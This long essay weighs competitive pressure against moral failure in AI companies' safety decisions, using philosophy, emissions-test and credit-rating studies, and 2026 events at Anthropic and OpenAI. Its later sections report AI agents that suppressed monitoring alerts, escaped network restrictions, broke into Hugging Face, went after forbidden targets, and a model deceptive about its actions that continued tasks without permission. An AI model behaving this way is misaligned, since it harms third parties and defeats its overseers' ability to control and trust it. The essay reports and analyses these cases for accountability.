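"A rival would do it anyway" assumes that the harm would happen on about the same scale whatever the company did, which is usually only partly true. Suppose 100,000 teenagers would have romantic conversations with Meta's chatbots if the company allowed it, and 40,000 of them would turn to a start-up's chatbot if it didn't. The excuse covers those 40,000, but not the other 60,000, who would have these conversations only because Meta allowed them. Several start-ups do offer such chatbots, but Meta's are built into messaging apps that people already use with their families, so rivals probably couldn't replace them completely.

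For advertiser checks, the assumption was plainly false, because Meta's main rival had already taken the safer course. In the race to build more capable models, it holds only if one more fast developer adds nothing to the danger. Even if it does hold, it shows only that restraint would have been futile, and a company can still be blamed for taking part in harm that others would have caused anyway.

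Other executives say their company must lead to influence standards. They assume that a leading company has more influence, that theirs will use it to make standards stricter, and that this will do more good than the extra speed does harm. There is some evidence for the first two assumptions. In September 2026 Altman said OpenAI would follow Anthropic in giving outside evaluators more access, as KJZZ noted. He might have ignored the same step by a minor developer. But a leading company can use its influence to weaken standards, as Meta did in Hong Kong. The excuse is hard to disprove because the benefits are always in the future. A company that was serious about influencing standards could announce which standard it hoped to change, by when, and what it would do if it failed.

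An executive who says "investors would replace me" is right only if investors have the power to remove her and would use it over this decision. Even then, it is a good excuse only if her successor would do worse. The excuse fails at Meta because Zuckerberg controls a majority of the shareholder votes. Anthropic's co-founders together hold a narrow majority of the votes on ordinary matters. At OpenAI, the board that fired Altman in 2023 had to take him back within days, which suggests he is difficult to remove.

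Where investors do have this power, an executive has a reason to limit which launches she opposes, but not to give way every time. Suppose she faces ten disputed launches, three of them seriously dangerous, and each time she insists on a delay, there is a 20% chance that investors replace her with someone who launches immediately. If she never insists, she keeps her job but delays none of the launches. If she insists only on delaying the three dangerous ones, she can expect to delay about two of them (0.8 + 0.64 + 0.51 = 1.95). If she insists on delaying all ten and the dangerous ones come last, she can expect to delay only 0.4 of the dangerous ones, because she will probably have lost her job by then.

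Losing the job is also a smaller sacrifice for a rich chief executive than for a middle manager with a mortgage, so the excuse might work for the manager even when it doesn't for her boss.

### Explaining a pattern and blaming a person

Sally Haslanger's *What is a (social) structural explanation?* (2016) discusses an example from Alan Garfinkel. A teacher decides before an exam that only one student will get an A, and Mary gets it. Her excellent essay explains why she got the A instead of one of her classmates, but not why only one student got an A, since that would have been true however well the others wrote. The explanation for that lies in the grading system and the positions it leaves for students to fill.

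In the same way, an executive's ambition may explain why her company was the first to release a poorly tested model, while competition explains why some company would release one. These are explanations of different things, so the structural one doesn't excuse her. The example also suggests that whoever set the rules may share the blame, since the teacher chose the grading system.

Iris Marion Young, a political philosopher, asked what people owe when nobody in particular has done wrong. In *Responsibility for Justice* (2011) she described Sandy, a single mother who has to leave her flat and can't find another she can afford within reach of her work. Sandy nearly becomes homeless, even though the landlords and agents she deals with obey the law and some treat her kindly. Young argued that everyone whose ordinary actions contribute to such an outcome shares a responsibility to change the system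 that produces it. This responsibility is about the future and doesn't imply guilt. How much a person should do depends partly on her power over the system and how much she benefits from it.

By this standard, the head of an AI company might be innocent of starting the race but have more responsibility than almost anyone else for ending it. Young still thought blame was appropriate for people who had identifiably done wrong.

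In a large organisation, it is hard to identify who is to blame. The political theorist Dennis Thompson called this "the problem of many hands" in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980). When many officials contribute to a policy, it is hard to say who is responsible for the result. Thompson was dissatisfied with the two easy answers, holding the person at the top responsible for everything or holding the whole group responsible together. He preferred to ask, for each person, whether the outcome depended on what she did or failed to do, and whether she acted from ignorance or under compulsion.

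Many people worked on Meta's chatbot rules. A lawyer who read only the chapter on medical advice could plead ignorance of the passages on children, though she might have to explain why she approved the whole document. Whoever wrote those passages couldn't plead ignorance, and neither could a manager who heard the request for parental controls and refused it, although an order from Zuckerberg might reduce the manager's blame. On Thompson's approach, each person's responsibility doesn't shrink merely because more people signed. If it did, a company could remove any amount of blame by adding reviewers.

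A common objection to Young is that her kind of responsibility is too comfortable for powerful people, who can accept it and go on as before. Martha Nussbaum made a version of this point in her foreword to Young's book, arguing that someone who has a duty to help change an unjust system and keeps failing to do so is at some point guilty of that failure. In her first year, a chief executive may not deserve blame for the absence of a common rule, but she probably does after five years of praising the idea in speeches and doing nothing to bring it about.

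Blame can also change the incentives that a structural explanation takes as given. Meta expected fines of up to $1 billion for scam advertisements, but the ones with the greatest legal risk brought in $3.5 billion every six months, so it could treat the fines as a business expense. When Taiwan threatened fines larger than the profits, Meta changed its conduct. It also dropped the rules on romance with children when a reporter was about to publish them. If companies respond to incentives as strongly as the structural explanation implies, they should respond to blame that loses them money or damages their reputation.

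But blame can also lead companies to keep quiet. When California sued OpenAI in November 2026 over the attack on Hugging Face, Attorney General Rob Bonta cited the company's own report that its agents had been able to suppress monitoring alerts, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). Other developers may conclude they should publish less. Suppose disclosing an incident costs a company 10 in lawsuits and lost customers, and a hidden incident has a one in five chance of coming out. Hiding it is cheaper on average unless discovery would cost more than 50. Courts and the public therefore have good reason to punish concealment much more severely than the incident itself.

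### What blame can attach to when the pressure is real

Even if rivals force a company to hurry, it still decides whether to disclose what went wrong. Hiding problems may help it compete, but also prevents customers and regulators from reducing the pressure, since they can't respond to a danger they don't know about.

In 2026 a New Mexico jury found that Meta had knowingly harmed children's mental health and hidden what it knew about child sexual exploitation on its platforms. Collins (2026), in *New Mexico attorney general hopes Meta ruling leads to Big Tech review*, put the total cost to the company at $942 million. The verdict concerned Meta's platforms, not its chatbots specifically.

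The allegations against OpenAI have not been tested in court. California claims that the company admitted to investigators that it lost control of agents in more than 80 incidents during testing, but publicly disclosed only 27, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). OpenAI may have considered the others too minor to report or may still have been investigating them. Florida has sued both the company and Altman personally, alleging that they suppressed internal safety warnings, according to the Florida Attorney General's *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*.

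An OpenAI spokesman replied to California that every major AI lab has identified the same challenge, the Associated Press reported. This structural defence may well explain why the agents escaped, but it does not answer the charge that OpenAI hid most of the incidents. Bonta's explanation is also partly structural. He blamed an internal culture that puts growth and rapid development ahead of safety, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI* (2026). New executives would inherit such a culture, but they would have the power to change it.

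Broken promises are also hard to blame on competition, because companies choose what to promise. OpenAI did not have to offer superalignment a fifth of its compute, and it already had competitors when it did. Competition would excuse breaking the promise only if it had become much worse than OpenAI could have foreseen, and in that case OpenAI should have said so. A company that openly rewrites a pledge deserves less blame than one that quietly fails to keep it, because openness gives people who relied on the pledge a chance to object or leave.

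The third thing that deserves blame is opposition to common rules. A company that would like to be careful but fears its rivals should welcome a rule that binds them all. If it opposes the rule, it may prefer the race, perhaps because it expects to win. A company can have honest reasons to oppose a particular rule, such as bad drafting or an exemption for the most dangerous competitor, but then it should be able to describe a version it would support.

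Meta supported a federal bill to stop states from regulating AI, but the bill failed in Congress. When a similar proposal appeared in November 2025, a coalition of 36 state attorneys general opposed it, according to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta, Bipartisan Coalition Urge Congress to Stand Up* (2025). Companies can reasonably prefer one national rule to fifty state ones, but a ban on state rules without a national rule to replace them would leave every developer as exposed to its rivals as before.

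Meta took a better approach to protecting teenagers in 2026, when it announced a $17 billion settlement with 52 attorneys general and called on TikTok and YouTube to adopt the same measures, because teenagers move between dozens of apps a day (Meta, 2026). That is a constructive response to the worry that if one company holds back, a rival won't, although Meta made it as part of the settlement. Two months later, nearly every state attorney general was asking Congress for stronger protections, according to Law360's *State AGs Tell Congress $17B Meta Deal Didn't Go Far Enough*.

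AI executives who have called for a slowdown should meet the same standard. If a legislature drafts a rule that would slow all their companies, their lobbyists should support it or publish a better draft.

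## What evidence separates the explanations, and what other industries show

One way to test whether a company hurries only because its rivals do is to see how it responds to a proposed rule that would apply to all of them. The structural and moral explanations also predict different conduct in at least four other situations.

| Situation | If the explanation is structural | If it is moral failure | What could mislead |
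|---|---|---|---|
| The same people come under more or less pressure | Their conduct changes with the pressure | Their conduct stays much the same | People choose when to move, and other things change too |
| Different leaders face the same pressure | They do much the same | Their conduct differs | Boards pick leaders to suit a decision already made, or pick the same sort of person each time |
| A safety measure costs nothing | The company adopts it | The company still neglects it | Few measures are free once staff time counts |
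| A common rule is on offer | The company supports it | The company opposes or weakens it | Companies may like rules that hurt rivals more, or dislike bad drafting |
| The company cuts safety work | It does so openly | It hides the cut | Competition can also reward hiding, and nobody counts successful concealment |

A change in behavior under pressure means little unless we know how strong the pressure was and how many people gave in to it. One executive might drop a safety test to avoid bankruptcy, while another might drop it to gain a week on a rival.

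### Explanations that fit everything

Supporters of the structural explanation can account for almost any event after it has happened. They can attribute a rushed model release to competition from rivals and a delayed one to fear of scandal, which is also an incentive. Because the explanation fits both outcomes, neither is evidence for it.

Suppose an observer thinks the two explanations are equally likely, and then a company rushes out a model after a rival's launch. If the rush was 80% likely under the structural explanation and 40% likely under the moral one, the observer should now favour the structural explanation by two to one. But if its supporters would have explained a delay equally well, the rush was only about 50% likely under it, and the odds fall to about five to four. The moral explanation can have the same problem. If a critic attributes every hasty launch to greed and every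 delay to public relations, neither outcome can change the critic's view. Both sides could avoid this by saying beforehand what they expect, for example that a company will match its rival's release date within a month, whoever is in charge.

Resignations fit both the structural and the moral explanation. Jan Leike's departure from OpenAI would be expected whether its leaders chose to neglect safety or competition left them unable to give his team the chips it wanted. Admissions of error are hardly better evidence. OpenAI admitted that releasing a GPT-4o update that flattered users was a mistake, but this doesn't show whether most other companies would have made the same one.

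Some of the best evidence on how departures change who is left in a workplace comes from garages that test car exhausts, where inspectors can cheat by passing cars that should fail. *Ethical fit, diversity, and attrition* reports that how long an inspector stayed at a new garage depended strongly on how closely his earlier level of fraud matched the garage's. Pierce found that inspectors who cheated, and inspectors at garages that cheated, kept their jobs longer.

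A researcher's conduct after leaving is more informative. If someone who complained of haste at one AI company takes charge of releases at another and is just as hasty, that supports the structural explanation.

### Garages with more rivals nearby

Private garages in New York State test car exhausts for a fee set by the state, about $27 around New York City and $11 elsewhere. Keeping a customer is worth far more than the fee, because servicing and repairing a car can cost over $2,000 a year, and owners whose cars fail are 11% less likely to come back the following year. Garages therefore have a reason to please owners by passing polluting cars, which harms everyone who breathes the air.

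*Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) examined 28 million computerised car tests at 11,423 garages between 2007 and 2010. It compared garages by their number of rivals within 0.2 miles, controlling for neighbourhood and each car's make, model, age and mileage. Each extra rival was associated with a pass rate about 0.09 percentage points higher. Garages passed 93% of cars, so this is about one extra pass for every 80 cars that would otherwise have failed.

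Areas with many testing stations differ from areas with few in many ways, so the researchers looked for cases where competition shouldn't affect results. Some stations test only their own organisation's vehicles, such as a city's police cars, so they have no customers to lose. Their pass rates did not rise with the number of stations nearby. Pass rates for luxury cars, whose owners are less likely to switch garages, did not rise either.

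The comparison between older and newer cars is the most persuasive evidence. A mechanic can hide a fault by clearing the car's computer, but this also leaves some of its self-checks unfinished. The rules allowed two unfinished checks on cars from model year 2000 or earlier and only one on newer cars, which made those harder to cheat on. Each extra rival raised the pass rate of the older cars by about 0.25 percentage points and had almost no effect on the newer ones.

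This is good evidence that rivalry encourages cheating, though Bennett and colleagues accept that it isn't conclusive, since garages choose where to open. At the stations that test only their own vehicles, the pass rate also fell by about 0.8 points for each neighbour, a much bigger change than the one they attribute to competition. Crowded areas may therefore differ in some way that the controls missed. The study also compares garages with one another and doesn't follow the same inspectors as rivals arrive.

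The stations without customers come close to testing how inspectors behave when safety costs them no money. Where these stations had no other stations nearby, their pass rate was about 4 percentage points lower than that of ordinary garages inspecting comparable vehicles. Ordinary garages fail about 7% of cars, so this is over 50% more failures. Cities and utilities may drive their vehicles harder, which may explain part of the difference.

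But nearby rivals explain only a little of the cheating. The researchers estimate that if no garage had had a rival within 0.2 miles, at least 39,000 more tests would have ended in failure over the four years, adding 2% to the roughly two million failures on record. Earlier studies in California, Mexico and New York estimated that inspectors fraudulently passed 20–50% of the cars that should have failed. If that range held here, nearby rivals would account for 2–8% of the fraud. The true share is probably higher, because drivers will travel more than 0.2 miles for an easy pass and the earlier studies looked at an older test that was easier to fake.

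This result could apply to AI even though AI has only a few leading developers. In New York, the first rival had about three times the average effect, and the pass rate stopped rising at around the sixth rival. Small changes in the pass rate can also do a lot of damage, since the dirtiest 5% of cars produce half of all emissions. Similarly, one badly tested model could do more harm than many well-tested ones prevent.

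The fixed price is a more important difference because it left garages with few other ways to compete. AI developers can offer lower prices or better models, so they have less need to compete by being careless, although careless testing can get a better model to customers sooner.

### Inspectors who change employers

In *Ethical Spillovers in Firms*, Pierce and Snyder (2008) came closer to observing the same people under different pressure. They followed 1,104 inspectors in a northern US state who worked for more than one garage in 2003 and 2004. They measured each garage's leniency using the tests that its other inspectors had done.

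Inspectors who moved to a garage with a pass rate 10 points higher raised their own by about 1.8 points on average, almost immediately. The increase would have been 10 points if the workplace decided everything, and zero if character did. Their beliefs about right and wrong had probably not changed that fast, so they seem to have been adjusting to what the new employer or colleagues wanted.

The effect varied with the size of the garage and the number of tests an inspector did. For the same 10-point gap, inspectors who moved to a large garage changed by about 4 points and those who moved to a small one by about 1.2. Inspectors who did more than 1,000 tests over the two years changed by only about 1 point, against 3.6 for the others. Any error in measuring a garage's leniency makes its influence look smaller, and the inspectors chose their own moves, perhaps to garages that already suited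 them. For these reasons, the results don't show that character is four times as important as the workplace.

A move also changes the employer but leaves the number of rivals the same. The closest parallel in AI is a safety researcher who goes from OpenAI to Anthropic. The managers and rewards differ, but the competition is much the same because the two companies are racing each other. Comparing the researcher's conduct before and after would therefore show the influence of the employer but not of the race. Showing the influence of the race would require a change that affects the whole industry, or a company that holds back on its own, as some did during the pauses of 2026.

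### Credit ratings after a third agency grew

Rating agencies resemble AI developers more closely than garages do, because there are few of them and their mistakes can take years to show. They grade bonds by how likely the borrower is to fail to pay. The borrower usually pays for the rating and wants a high one, while investors want an accurate one.

Moody's and Standard & Poor's long dominated the credit rating business. Then Fitch, a smaller agency, increased its share of ratings in the typical industry from less than a tenth in 1997 to about a third in 2007. It gained much more in real estate, for example, than in transport. Becker and Milbourn (2011), in *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?*, used these differences to compare how the two older agencies behaved where Fitch was strong and where it was weak.

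Where Fitch had a larger market share, the older agencies gave higher ratings. A rise of 14 percentage points in Fitch's share, which is fairly large, went with a one-step upgrade for about one firm in five. When Becker and Milbourn compared each firm only with itself, the figure was one in nine. The ratings also became worse at identifying which firms were likely to default. Where Fitch's share was low, firms that Standard & Poor's rated speculative were 7.7 times as likely to default within three years as those it considered safe enough to be "investment grade", compared with only 2.2 times where Fitch's share was high.

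The second finding rests on fewer than 200 defaults, and the contrast is smaller on a finer rating scale. On that scale, where Fitch was weak, a firm with the most common speculative rating was 2.4 times as likely to default as one with the most common investment-grade rating, compared with 1.5 times as likely where Fitch was strong.

Becker and Milbourn think the older agencies had less reason to protect their reputations once they expected smaller future profits. Suppose that inflating a rating raises an agency's profit by 2 now, with a 20% risk of losing all its later profits. If those later profits are worth 15, the expected loss is 3, so the agency does better by rating honestly. If a new rival reduces them to 8, the expected loss is only 1.6, and the same managers now gain by inflating the rating.

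Researchers disagree about whether Fitch's growth caused the change. Becker and Milbourn found no sign that Fitch had grown faster in industries where defaults were harder to predict. But *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?* (2015) found that the link between Fitch's market share and higher ratings disappeared after accounting for unobserved differences between industries.

The effect may also depend on which rival grows. Alsakka's *Does competition improve sovereign credit rating quality*, a study of the ratings of governments from 2000 to 2016, found that Moody's and Standard & Poor's gave higher ratings after Fitch gained market share, but lower ones after another agency, DBRS, did. Pressure from regulators weakened any tendency to inflate ratings.

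If the reputation theory is right, it should apply even more strongly to the worst risks from AI. A bond either defaults or is repaid within its lifetime, and enough bonds default that people can compare rating agencies' records. There is no comparable record for AI catastrophes, so a developer that neglects these risks can keep a good reputation for a long time.

The closest parallel to a rating agency is an outside firm that a developer pays to test its models, rather than the developer itself. If several testing firms compete for a few large clients, a developer could give its business to the most lenient one. Adding more testing firms would then make the tests less reliable unless someone other than the developer chose the tester.

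### Leaders who move between firms

The best-known evidence on individual leaders is Bertrand and Schoar's *Managing with Style* (2003), which followed about 500 top managers who had each worked for at least two large American firms. Even after controlling for firm and year, Bertrand and Schoar found that some managers borrowed more or bought more companies than others, and that managers' habits at one firm helped predict changes at the next.

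But boards choose chief executives who suit their plans. A board that has decided to cut costs will look for a cost-cutter, who then seems to have caused the cuts. Fee and colleagues (2013), in *Managers with and without Style*, therefore studied firms whose chief executives had left for reasons unrelated to policy, such as death or illness. Those firms' policies changed no more than usual afterwards, which suggests that much of the influence attributed to leaders comes from the boards that choose them.

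Neither study measured safety or honesty. AI leaders may also matter more than the typical manager, because some of them, like Mark Zuckerberg, control their companies, so their boards can't replace them with someone who suits a new plan.

With so few leading developers, a leader's influence is nearly impossible to separate from the company's. Four developers with different leaders weakened their pledges to pause, which favours the structural explanation, but they may have copied one another. An unplanned change of leader at one company, while its rivals and investors stayed the same, would be a better test. Altman's removal from OpenAI in 2023 was too brief to provide one.

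### Morals in laboratory markets

Experimenters can randomly assign people to a market, which avoids the problem of people choosing their own circumstances. For *Morals and Markets* (2013), Falk and Szech offered students in Germany a choice between €10 and saving the life of a healthy laboratory mouse that was otherwise going to die. Among students who decided alone, 46% took the money. In another version, a seller and a buyer bargained over how to divide €20, and the mouse died if they made a deal. In these pairs, 72% of sellers were willing to trade for €10 or less, compared with 76% in markets with many buyers and sellers.

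Only a minority of the students who decided alone chose this conduct, while a large majority of similar people chose it as sellers. This difference fits the structural explanation, but the comparison is weaker than it looks because the sellers had traded over several rounds, while the students who decided alone did so once.

In *Does Market Interaction Erode Moral Values?* (2023), Bartling, Fehr and Özdemir reproduced the gap, added the missing comparisons, and concluded that repetition had caused it, not the market. If people get used to a compromise by making it often, a company that releases twenty models a year could lower its standards even if it had no competitors.

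Huber and colleagues (2023), in *Competition and moral behavior*, ran a much larger test of the general claim that competition makes people behave worse. They invited research teams to design experiments, picked 45 of the 95 designs at random, and ran them online with 18,123 participants. On average, competition made behaviour slightly worse, by about a tenth of a standard deviation. If 50% of people behaved well without competition, about 46% would do so with it.

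The results also varied between designs by more than chance would explain. Each design had about 400 participants, and the reported spread implies that the true effects have a standard deviation of roughly 0.16. If the effects follow a bell curve, competition would improve behaviour in about a quarter of such designs, so a critic and a defender of markets could each run one reasonable experiment and find support for their view.

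Thanassoulis (2022) modelled one possible reason for such differences. In his model, markets with many small firms are not vulnerable to misconduct if the ethical dilemma provokes an emotional response, or if firms respond to new competitors by finding a niche. Most people respond emotionally to a chatbot's romance with a child, but probably not to a decision to spend one week instead of four checking whether a model deceives its developers, even if that decision is more dangerous.

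Participants in these experiments decided within minutes, for small sums and without colleagues to warn them. An AI executive has far more to gain from winning, but also more time to think and more responsibility. Fernández Domingos and Han's simulated AI race is closer in subject, but it had no version without a rival for comparison. The laboratory evidence doesn't justify assuming that competition corrupts nearly everyone. Someone who thinks the AI race does so has to show what makes it worse than the average contest.

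### When competition makes products safer

Companies in competitive markets sometimes take more care. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are Corporate Misdeeds Deterred by Market Competition?* (2023) describes a study in which firms under competitive pressure tended to spend more on safety and had lower injury rates. Firms did worse in the market after engaging in misconduct, but the effect was significant only where they faced competition. That is plausible, because customers can punish a firm only if they can buy from a competitor. They also have to find out what the firm did, so the result provides little evidence about hidden misconduct.

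English hospitals, like New York's garages, had fixed prices, so they had to compete on quality. But patients want to survive, whereas motorists want their cars to pass inspection. In 2006 the government introduced reforms that encouraged hospitals to compete for patients. *Death by Market Power* (Gaynor, Moreno-Serra and Propper, 2013) found that patients became less likely to die where hospitals faced more competition, and that treatment cost no more.

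Competition has had different effects even among people who sell judgements. Becker and Milbourn cite research in which ratings of insurance companies improved after a second agency entered the market. They also cite good effects of competition among analysts who recommend shares. Investors who use these recommendations pay for them indirectly, and many of the forecasts soon prove right or wrong.

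| Service | Who chooses the provider | Who suffers from errors | When errors show | Apparent effect of competition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exhaust tests | Car owner | The public | Rarely | Worse |
| Corporate bond ratings | Borrower | Investors | Often after years | Worse, but disputed |
| Share recommendations | Investors | Investors | Soon | Better |
| English hospital care | Patients and their doctors | Patients | Often soon | Better |

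With so few cases, the pattern could be a coincidence, but it fits the theory that competition improves what buyers can see and care about. In AI, competition would then push companies to stop coding agents from deleting customers' files, but not to stop models from helping someone attack a third party.

A developer's good record on harms that its customers notice is therefore weak evidence about how it handles harms to outsiders. Safety spending is also hard to read as a sign of character. A company may spend heavily on preventing deleted files because customers demand it, while the same executives may spend little on risks to outsiders. Spending on harms that no customer would notice is better evidence of what the executives value.

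### Rules and concealment

A common rule relieves competitive pressure only if companies can't easily evade it. Every garage in New York had to follow the limits on unfinished checks, but the looser limit for older cars left room for cheating, and garages with more rivals passed those cars more often. Under the stricter limit for newer cars, the number of rivals had almost no effect. This supports the structural explanation, because the same owners and inspectors handled both groups of cars.

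Tougher standards alone may not be enough. Pierce and Snyder found in *Discretion and manipulation by experts* that when a state tightened its emissions limits, more than half of the cars newly at risk of failing passed as soon as the change took effect. Owners are unlikely to have repaired so many cars at once, which suggests that inspectors passed some cars that should have failed. A rule that makes AI developers pass a safety test would have the same weakness if each developer graded its own test.

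A company might therefore support a common rule because it expects to evade it. Its support is better evidence of good faith if it also accepts inspectors it doesn't choose and gives them enough access to catch it cheating.

The garages also complicate the idea that concealment points to moral failure. Every fraudulent pass hides a dirty car from the state, and such passes seem to have been more common where garages had more rivals, so competition can encourage concealment as well as haste. Yet many garages resisted. In a covert audit in Salt Lake City in 2001, nearly 10% of garages openly tested one car in place of another, so about nine in ten did not use that trick in front of the auditors. A garage owner who cheated could therefore fairly say that competition had tempted him, but not that anyone in his position would have done the same.

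Concealment is better evidence of moral failure when it brings no competitive advantage. Suppose a regulator promises to keep reports of AI incidents confidential, and a developer still leaves out the worst ones. Fear of losing customers can't explain the omission. The developer might fear a fine, but then it would be trying to avoid accountability for what it had done rather than keep up with a rival.

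## What AI companies did when the pressure changed

In 2026 Anthropic rewrote its promise to pause, OpenAI paused training twice and shelved a model it had planned to release, and the heads of both companies, Dario Amodei and Sam Altman, called for the industry to slow down. Both men were in charge throughout, and their companies competed as hard as ever. But the consequences of carelessness became more serious in July, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face.

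### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The policy required the company to have matching safeguards ready if a model reached a dangerous capability, such as helping someone make a biological weapon. It implicitly required Anthropic to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" whenever its development outpaced its safety procedures, as quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*.

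Version 3.0 dropped that requirement on 24 February 2026. Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons in its announcement. Its tests often couldn't establish whether a model had crossed a threshold, which made it hard to persuade anyone else to act. Governments had moved slowly and now cared more about competitiveness. And a single company might be unable to build the safeguards for the most capable models. As an example, Anthropic cited the strictest security standard in a RAND report, which RAND considered "currently not possible" to meet. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research organisation GovAI, identifies the main justification as a collective action problem, in which the danger depends on what every leading developer does and a company that slowed down alone would fall behind.

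Only the last of the three reasons bears on whether Anthropic could have kept its promise, and it is weaker than it seems. The old policy required the company to stop training stronger models until it had the safeguards, and it could always have stopped, even if the safeguards were impossible to build. Stopping might have meant losing its place as a leading developer, which is a real loss but not the same as going out of business. Anthropic had positive cash flow of $3.9 billion in the first half of 2026, according to thezvi, so it could probably have survived a pause of some months, though perhaps not an indefinite one.

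Anthropic also hadn't yet had to give up much to keep the promise. It had introduced the safeguards for its current models in May 2025 at what it called reasonable cost, and it rewrote the policy before reaching the levels that worried it, in response to pressure it expected. In its favour, it did this openly and rejected the easier option of defining the later safeguards so loosely that any model would pass. But because it withdrew early, nobody will find out whether rivals would have matched a real pause. OpenAI and Google DeepMind had followed Anthropic before, adopting broadly similar policies within months of the first version.

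People disagree about whether Anthropic broke its word. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal post from inside the company, points out that the policy had always allowed Anthropic to revise key commitments if other developers weren't making similar ones, but concedes that it was easy to get the impression of a company "binding ourselves to the mast". A commenter on the post's LessWrong copy quoted an earlier description of such commitments, in which developers would delay a model if its safeguards weren't ready, and thought it would be strange if that had meant "unless other groups are not also delaying". According to thezvi's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, many outsiders who follow the company closely believe that it broke its commitments.

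The escape clause helps defend Anthropic against the charge that it broke a promise, but it weakens the company's use of competition as a justification. If Anthropic wrote the clause because it foresaw that rivals might not hold back, then it knew in 2023 that keeping the promise could put it at a disadvantage, and it still accepted credit for making it.

The new policy separates what Anthropic will do regardless of what its rivals do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It also requires the company to publish a roadmap of non-binding safety goals and a report on its models' risks every three to six months. The goals vary in difficulty. Anthropic (2026) announced on 2 April that it had achieved two of them, which took five weeks, and goals met that quickly are unlikely to delay a model. One of the two was to launch some ambitious security research projects, and Anthropic replaced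 it with more detailed goals for those projects.

Later amendments restored some outside authority. In April Anthropic allowed the independent trust that elects most of its board to request outside reviews of the risk reports and to approve the reviewers. It also clarified that it could still pause whenever it saw fit. A company that is free to pause acts differently from one that is required to pause only when pausing would hurt its business.

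Structural pressures explain much of this episode. Anthropic gave a structural reason for its decision, other developers weakened similar pledges, and Anthropic has described in writing the common rule it would prefer. But its leaders had options between a promise that could put them at a competitive disadvantage and no promise at all. They could, for example, have kept a duty to pause for a fixed period, long enough to see whether other developers would pause too.

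### OpenAI's two pauses

After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI stopped its most advanced models in its research clusters from running code or using tools that could reach the internet. It then reviewed the work case by case before allowing it to resume. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release and postponed its largest planned reinforcement learning run.

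On 7 August the company slowed work on GPT-6 Astra, which had played no part in the break-in. Internal tests suggested that Astra might be able to find and exploit unknown flaws in well-protected computer systems without human help. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), this may have been the first time a leading developer had committed to slowing one of its models because of its hacking ability. A White House official told Axios that OpenAI had informed the administration voluntarily.

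The delay was short. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the company restarted the large training run on 28 August and on 1 September declared Astra safe enough to release. Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026) reported that a phased release began two days later, initially limited to businesses.

The second pause began after 20 September, when a research model in training got around its network restrictions and reached a public chatbot. OpenAI's monitoring system raised an alert after 15 minutes, and staff stopped the run about two and a half hours later, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*. Under the rules OpenAI had described in August, staff had to pause any activity that triggered a highest-priority alert unless they could show within 30 minutes that the alert was false. If this alert was in that class,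 they took about five times as long as the rules allowed.

OpenAI then halted training, evaluation and tool use with its most capable models. It resumed 11 days later, on 1 October, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

| What OpenAI held back in 2026 | For how long | What prompted it |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on models meant for release | Two weeks | The Hugging Face break-in |
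| Its largest planned training run | Until 28 August | The break-in and concern about stronger models |
| Parts of Astra's development and release | Until 3 September | Internal tests of hacking ability |
| Training, evaluation and tool use with its most capable models | 11 days | A research model reaching the internet |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | Never released | Internal tests of honesty and obedience |

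A cynic could say OpenAI had little choice. Its agents had attacked another company, and a second attack might have brought lawsuits, new laws and lost customers. Similarly, a factory owner stops the line after a fire whether or not she cares about her workers, because another fire could close the factory. Self-interest could account for both pauses.

Still, OpenAI used the September pause for safety work. It set teams of agents to break out of their restricted environments, and they found previously unknown software flaws that let them escape and reach the live internet. OpenAI fixed those flaws before it resumed training. In August it had also prioritized moving safety and alignment research to its more secure systems, while much of the other work on Astra had to wait.

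The new monitoring needs computing for as long as it runs. OpenAI estimated that it uses about 20% as much as the model activity it checks, not 20% of the company's total. That is a lot for a company that had kept its superalignment team so short of chips. Competition was no weaker in 2026 than in 2023, so it can't by itself explain why OpenAI found chips for monitoring but not for superalignment. A more likely reason is that monitoring protects the company from accidents this year, whereas the superalignment team was studying models that didn't exist yet.

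OpenAI has promised to slow down or stop if it finds that continuing would pose an unacceptable risk, and it presents the August pause as an example of keeping that promise. However, the company itself decides what is unacceptable and when the danger has passed. In OpenAI's own trap tests, an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, went after forbidden targets 56% of the time, and Astra never did. The UK AI Security Institute, testing Astra in different simulations, found it more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to carry out unauthorised attacks. Both results may be right, since a model's behaviour can vary between settings, but a company that wants to release a model has a reason to give more weight to the reassuring test.

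### The model OpenAI shelved

In late September, a day before its annual developer conference, OpenAI cancelled the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". It did worse than its predecessor on two safety evaluations and was more deceptive about what it had done, according to The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns*. It sometimes continued tasks without asking permission, or used outside tools when that was unsafe.

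The model had also become less prone to "laziness", OpenAI's term for giving up before a task is complete, which probably made the decision harder. Someone interested only in how many tasks a model finished might have preferred the version OpenAI rejected. According to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*, Jain said it was difficult to make a model push through obstacles while keeping it within its permitted limits.

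But a business that gives an agent access to its files wants the agent to ask before deleting them and to report honestly whether it did. Customers would have noticed many of these faults and blamed OpenAI. Competition tends to improve what buyers can see, so a company with no concern for outsiders might also have shelved this model. OpenAI would have given better evidence of conscience by withholding a model that its customers loved and that endangered only other people.

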